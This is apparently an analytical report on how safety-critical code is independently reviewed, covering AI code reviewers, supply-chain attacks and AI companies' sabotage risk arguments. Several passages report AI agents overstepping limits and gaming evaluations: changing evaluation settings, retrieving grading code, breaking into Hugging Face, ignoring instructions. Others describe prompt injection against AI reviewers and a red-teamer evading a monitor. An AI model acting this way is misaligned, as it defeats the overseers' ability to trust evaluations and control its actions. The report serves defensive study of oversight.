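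Anthropic's Claude Approvals handles its policy more safely. It reads the policy from the project's main code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it, and it follows the strictest rule when several match. The product is very new, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, dates the launch of the package that includes it to the week of 24 November. The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the project makes it a required check on GitHub, a step that is easy to overlook.

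Both companies' products can review code that an AI wrote, which raises the question of who counts as a second person. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Copilot writes a change and asks someone to review it, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. This sensibly addresses the problem of one person controlling two accounts, as long as the other reviewer isn't Copilot too. The problem is older than AI review. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop people from using automated jobs to approve their own changes, but left such approvals counting by default so that existing projects wouldn't break.

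GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. For safety tooling, the most reasonable policy is to let Copilot's approval replace a person's only on files that can't affect a safety decision, such as documentation. A team that wants Copilot to review critical code as well can raise the required number of approvals by one, so that the same number of people must still approve each change.

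### Why an AI reviewer should hold no passwords

An AI reviewer reads text from strangers, which may contain instructions meant for it. A project should therefore assume that somebody will eventually mislead its reviewer, and decide in advance what a misled reviewer would be able to do. A reviewer that holds a password could reveal it in a public comment, and one that can merge changes could accept the attacker's code. If the reviewer has no password and can't merge, the worst it can do to the project directly is write a misleading review.

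*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that run automatically on outside contributions. It discusses a safeguard that requires a maintainer to approve each run before the agent starts. If the maintainer refuses, none of the attacks can work, because the agent never reads the text. Once the maintainer approves, the safeguard doesn't limit the agent or clean up what it reads. Outside contributors also lose immediate reviews, because they have to wait for a person to look at their contribution first.

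A similar rule could have helped Datadog in February 2026, when a pipeline ran an attacker's command sixteen seconds before the AI reviewer sent an alert. If the rule had covered that job, the command would not have run until a person approved it, and the alert would probably have arrived first. The job's limited permissions did help.

Isbarov and colleagues also tested advisory-only permissions, under which the agent can comment but can't merge. This stopped the agent from merging anything itself, but all nine attacks in the test still achieved their original aims. Four of those attacks aimed to distort the agent's judgement of the code, and a maintainer who trusts the resulting review may merge the change by hand. Taking away the power to merge is necessary, but somebody still has to read the code without relying on the AI's verdict. If the AI's approval counts towards the required number,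 the AI regains some of that power, or all of it when only one approval is needed.

A team can run an AI reviewer on a read-only copy of the code, in an isolated environment with no passwords, and have a separate program post its comments. The reviewer then loses some useful information. Copilot, for instance, can consult connected tools such as issue trackers during a review unless an administrator turns this off. The reviewer can learn from those tools why a change is needed, but they also give it more private material to reveal if it is misled. GitHub lets administrators reduce this risk without removing the tools by restricting which internet addresses the reviewer can reach.

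### Checking the package against the source

After the merge, a project can still use reproducible builds to check that users receive what the reviewers approved. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical package. Outsiders can then build the package themselves and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, either the build isn't fully reproducible or something got into the published package that wasn't in the source.

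Rebuilding from source would have exposed the malicious component in the event-stream case, because its published package didn't match its source. It would have been less useful against xz. Linux distributions built xz from a release archive that already contained the attacker's additions, so rebuilding from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra material, but such archives normally contain some generated files that aren't in the repository, so a difference alone wouldn't have looked suspicious.

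Making a build reproducible can take a lot of work, because developers have to remove every source of variation, including the date and time that many tools write into their output. A reproducible build protects users only if someone independent rebuilds the software and checks that the results match.

A signed record of origin, which SLSA calls provenance, is easier to produce. The build service records which source version and instructions it used for a package, then signs the record so that others can detect a forgery. SLSA's lowest build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. Users' installation tools can then refuse packages without a valid record.

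A release record can be genuine even when the release is bad. The attackers who compromised Trivy used a service account to trigger the project's release process, so a record from that process could have been genuine. It would have protected users only if they had also required evidence that the source code had been reviewed. SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change.

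Teams that used trivy-action could have protected themselves more simply by selecting a version by its fingerprint, a long number calculated from the code. If the code changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. Their pipelines selected versions by label instead, and the attackers had changed the code behind the labels. The drawback of using a fingerprint is that someone has to update it to get each new release, including fixes.

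### Waiting before updating

Users can also wait before installing a new release. The malicious Trivy scanner was available for about four hours, and the period covered by Docker's warning lasted 79 hours. A team that waited a week before adopting any release would have avoided both. Waiting would have helped less against xz, because Freund's public warning came 34 days after the first malicious release.

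The wait also delays real security fixes. A team can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker can abuse these exceptions by calling a malicious release urgent, much as Jia Tan published a supposed fix for the memory errors. Someone should test an urgent fix before letting it skip the wait, using the exploit test if there is one.

Waiting to install a new release gives others time to find an attack in it, and many discoveries don't depend on ordinary users. The Trivy team itself identified the first attack, and security companies scan new packages as they appear. But some attacks are found only because someone is running the new version, so if everyone waits, discovery can be postponed too. Freund found the backdoor because he was running a development version of Debian. Waiting also helps much less against a subtle weakness like the nine lines in the scanner, which could go unnoticed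 for years.

### Finding and undoing the damage

To find quiet weaknesses, a team can give the running tool a problem it must catch, which is the closest equivalent to a proof test in a chemical plant. For example, the team could scan a file with a known vulnerability every day and raise an alarm if the report comes back clean. People who test AI models could give a scorer answers they already know to be dangerous. The sample should vary, and somebody outside the project should keep part of it secret, because a saboteur can avoid any test published with the code. The nine-line change would pass this kind of test unless one of the test files was slow to unpack.

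Monitoring for intruders works best when it targets actions an attacker can't easily avoid. An alert within minutes of the Todoist attacker creating new accounts would have come more than four hours before the main download. Such alerts take staff time, especially at night, and a volunteer project can't expect anyone to be awake. The project can at least send every alert to two people, so that a single maintainer can't explain it away as Jia Tan did with the memory errors.

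Once a team finds a harmful change, it has to return to a safe version, so it should practise this beforehand and know which older release has no serious vulnerabilities of its own. Stolen passwords will still work after the team goes back, so it also has to replace every one of them. Trivy replaced most of its passwords but missed a few, which led to serious harm.

After restoring a safety tool, the team also has to find and repeat the checks that the faulty version ran, a step that ordinary software doesn't need. Restoring a scanner doesn't remove the files that the faulty version wrongly declared clean, and restoring an AI evaluation leaves its earlier wrong results in circulation. The team can find those checks only if it recorded which version of the tool produced each result, so it should start keeping that record before anything goes wrong.

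### Independent verification in safety standards

Industries where software can kill people have required independent checks for decades. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant. It requires people who weren't responsible for the work to assess it, and the required independence grows with the system's importance. An independent person can be enough at the lowest of its four safety levels, but at the highest the assessors have to come from a separate organisation.

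DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, sets a list of objectives and specifies which of them someone other than the developer must verify:

| Level | Possible effect of a failure | Objectives | Requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

An ordinary code-review rule requires the same number of approvals whether a change affects a scanner's display colours or its verdicts. Both standards instead concentrate independent checking where a failure would do the most harm. An open-source project can do something similar by naming owners for critical files.

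The standards also change what the second person checks. A reviewer of a pull request usually starts from the diff and checks whether it looks right. Under DO-178C, developers must trace code to written requirements, and the tests come from those requirements too. For example, a scanner might be required to "report every file that was not fully scanned". Someone testing that requirement would try a file that times out, and the nine-line change would fail.

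DO-178C allows a tool to do some of the independent verification. But if the tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the team must qualify it by producing evidence that it works reliably for that purpose. An AI reviewer whose approval replaces a person's is in a similar position, and the public evidence that such reviewers are reliable would hardly be enough. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, PRGuard changed its verdict on up to a quarter of pull requests when it reviewed them again.

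The full aviation process would be too slow for most safety tooling. A scanner has to recognise new vulnerabilities every day, while an aircraft's control software may go years without a change. A scanner's developers could apply the stricter process only to the small part that decides whether a file is clean, and update the list of known vulnerabilities separately, under lighter rules. Both standards are aimed mainly at honest mistakes, though, and an independent assessor can be deceived or bribed.

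## How AI companies review their own safety code

AI companies largely decide how independent the reviews of their safety code should be. This code includes evaluations that test a model, software that monitors its actions, and security software that limits what it can access. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described parts of their review process, and both use AI to write and review code.

### Who writes the code and who reviews it

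In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. If they haven't increased the time they spend on review, each line gets about an eighth of the review time it got in 2024.

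Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes three checks on a pull request. A person reviews the code before it is merged into a shared codebase. A Claude model looks for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Automated tests then confirm that certain security rules still hold. For instance, they check that two machines that shouldn't be able to communicate still can't. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview lists the same checks, with a newer Claude model as the AI reviewer.

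Anthropic says that humans review the large majority of the nontrivial code it uses directly for model development or infrastructure, but only some of its research code. It also says that security-relevant code is reviewed much more consistently than code for early-stage research. It is less clear whether evaluation code counts as security-relevant or as research code. If Anthropic treats a scorer that a researcher wrote for an experiment as research code, the code used to judge whether a model looks safe could get the weakest review.

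At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when given only the diff.

OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a possible fault as:

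P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being right, takes an hour to check and, if wrong, loses trust equivalent to two more hours of work. If the fault would waste ten hours, the warning is worth 1 − 1 − 1.8 = −1.8 hours, and the reviewer should leave it out. If the fault would instead disable a safety monitor and waste a thousand hours, the same warning is worth about 97 hours. OpenAI lets teams adjust this balance for each repository, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the company makes the reviewer more sensitive for its own evaluation and monitoring code, or what share of its code AI writes.

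Google DeepMind's human review of CodeMender's fixes covered other people's software, so it shows little about how the company reviews changes to its own evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

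### How review is supposed to reduce the risk

Anthropic makes the most detailed public argument that code review helps to stop a model from weakening safety work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's models that summer was very low but not fully negligible. The two 2026 reports consider, among other dangers, a model that plants a few damaging bugs in safety research and one that leaves backdoors for later models to use. For both, the argument runs roughly as follows:

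1. The model is unlikely to try.
2. If it did, it would have to get past the employee using it, the automatic monitoring of its work and the review of its pull request.
3. It isn't subtle enough to do that reliably.
4. Catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others.
5. Staff could reverse most of the harm if they caught it reasonably quickly.

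Anthropic rates monitoring and review together as "moderate" protection against these dangers, but as "weak" against a model that consistently does slightly poor safety research, since each lapse would look like an honest error. The argument therefore relies only partly on review, which doesn't have to be nearly perfect if the argument's other steps are sound.

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). That record is useful evidence about how the model behaves, but very weak evidence about whether a reviewer at Anthropic would notice a sabotaged scorer.

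### Whether a model would try

On Anthropic's research blog, Lynch and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Researchers build such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary work, but they do make it harder to assume that a model would never try it.

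A model could also weaken a safeguard without planning to undermine safety work. According to Anthropic's April report, Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around a technical obstacle, usually openly. The company thought that if the model ever inserted a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to finish some other task. Mythos 5's attack during AISI's July test also served its assigned task. Reviewers should therefore check what a change allows, even if its author seems to have an innocent reason for it.

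Tests of a model's intentions are also hard to interpret. AISI put four Claude models through simulated safety research tasks. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the researchers warned that the models may have recognised the tests. If so, the measured rate of sabotage could be too low.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

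### What a harmful change would have to get past

The employee using the model is probably the weakest of the three checks. Anthropic reported in February that most users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved code changes automatically. Claude Code usually shows people any command that isn't on their approved list before running it, but this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic says people become less careful because almost none of the commands they check are malicious. Maintainers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real attack have the same problem.

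The automatic monitoring produced about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. But the test left out the filter that decides which alerts go further, so the share of attacks a person would have seen could have been much lower.

By April, staff were reading about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic also let a METR staff member attack the monitoring for three weeks. The attacker found several new weaknesses, and the best strategy got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and use such a strategy without being told about it, but concedes that its protections depend significantly on secrecy. The same report describes the model as better at subtlety than its predecessors but still limited, so this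 part of the argument will weaken as models improve.

AI companies rely heavily on pull request review to catch sabotage in shared code. Sabotage may pass review without being very subtle, since human and AI reviewers both often overlook a missing check. When one company's models both write and review the code, the AI reviewer may also share the author's blind spots.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes entirely by itself. Those comments lead to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, but they acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid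 its own checks.

These rates are weak evidence about sabotage because they only cover problems that the reviewer noticed. A flaw that both Codex and the reviewer missed would not change either rate. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, and it consistently found more of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's. The problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find, or Codex and the reviewer may share blind spots.

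Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the reviewer a serious risk. The reviewer makes no comment on 64% of Codex's own pull requests, so developers usually see a clean result and could easily start to treat it as proof that the code is safe.

### Catching a few attempts, and catching them in time

Suppose each harmful change has an independent 10% chance of detection. Staff would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 attempts, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that made one attempt. The claim that a low detection rate is enough therefore depends heavily on how many attempts a model makes.

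Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all. To support this, Anthropic considers a model that attacks at each opportunity with a fixed probability, chosen to maximize the chance of exactly one attack. Given many opportunities, even this model would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

However, in more than half of those cases it never attacks. Among the cases where it does attack, it attacks exactly once about 58% of the time, so the calculation doesn't show that a model that attacks would probably do so again. A model that attacked three times on average would attack more than once in about 84% of the cases where it attacked at all. But a model that attacked less often than in Anthropic's example would be even more likely to attack only once, if it attacked at all.

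Reviewers are also less likely to catch at least one of several sabotage attempts if all of them exploit the same blind spot. A reviewer who never checks the file that writes the scanner's report could approve twenty changes like the nine-line one.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during three evaluations because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz reasonably asks whether a company that missed this for so long would notice the behaviour that its risk argument assumes it will notice.

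Anthropic had already acknowledged in its April report that its main monitoring didn't cover most evaluations, although the company kept records of them. The incidents show that "reasonably quickly" can't be assumed, and three months is long enough for a company to release a new model based on a faulty evaluation. They don't show that pull request review failed.

### The changes of July 19

On 19 July 2026, five AI agents at OpenAI ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. They built on other agents' earlier work. This is OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026).

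The agents acted directly on OpenAI's computers, so reviewing every pull request offered no protection. The Trivy attackers also bypassed review. Even when an evaluation's code is exactly what the reviewers approved, the settings on the machine that runs it can be different. Someone who later inspected only the shared code might wrongly conclude that the evaluation was sound.

Grading code is an obvious target for an agent trying to score well. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent with that motive could damage a safety evaluation even if it didn't care about safety research.

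On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training containers (isolated work environments), according to Gear Live (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that the company had slowed some training to strengthen security and monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (quoted by Mowshowitz).

A company can reduce this risk by keeping grading code and evaluation settings on machines that the tested agents can't reach. It can also compare the settings in use with the approved ones before and after each evaluation, and discard the result if they differ. The comparison has to run somewhere the agents can't change it.

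Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so their report is a much weaker independent check on what happened on 19 July.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, including company equipment, a workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the conclusions METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it would help malicious actors, and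 that it wants evaluators to report on the unpublished material instead.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the first results from Anthropic. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge that evidence for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. It let METR disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings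 depended on them, and METR published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is a good sign for its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both documents are about automated research, though, so they don't measure how well anyone reviews safety code. An assessor with this much access could test that if the company agreed.

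### Figures the companies don't publish

One figure from Anthropic comes fairly close to a detection rate for code review. An automated Claude reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Those were presumably honest mistakes in a consumer product, and the figure leaves out human reviewers. Anthropic's two 2026 reports and OpenAI's account of its reviewer don't give:

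- the block rate, diagnosis rate and false alarm rate of human and AI reviewers on faults planted in the company's own evaluation, monitoring or security code
- the share of changes to that code that a person reads before the merge, and how long the person spends on them
- how often someone merges a change despite an unresolved security warning
- how often the settings of a running evaluation differ from the approved ones
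- how long faults in safety code usually last before anyone finds them

The missing detection rate matters most, because Anthropic's argument partly depends on it. The February report lists discoveries that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including that a model of similar ability can insert an effective backdoor into the production code and keep it undetected. This would count even if the model had been instructed to try. Anthropic could test this on a private copy of the code with its usual reviewers, but the report gives no result from such a test.

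The company has a fair reason to keep some details secret. A breakdown by type of flaw would show a saboteur which flaws to use, and future models might learn it from their training data. But the company could publish the overall detection rate with the number of flaws tested, and let METR check the rest.
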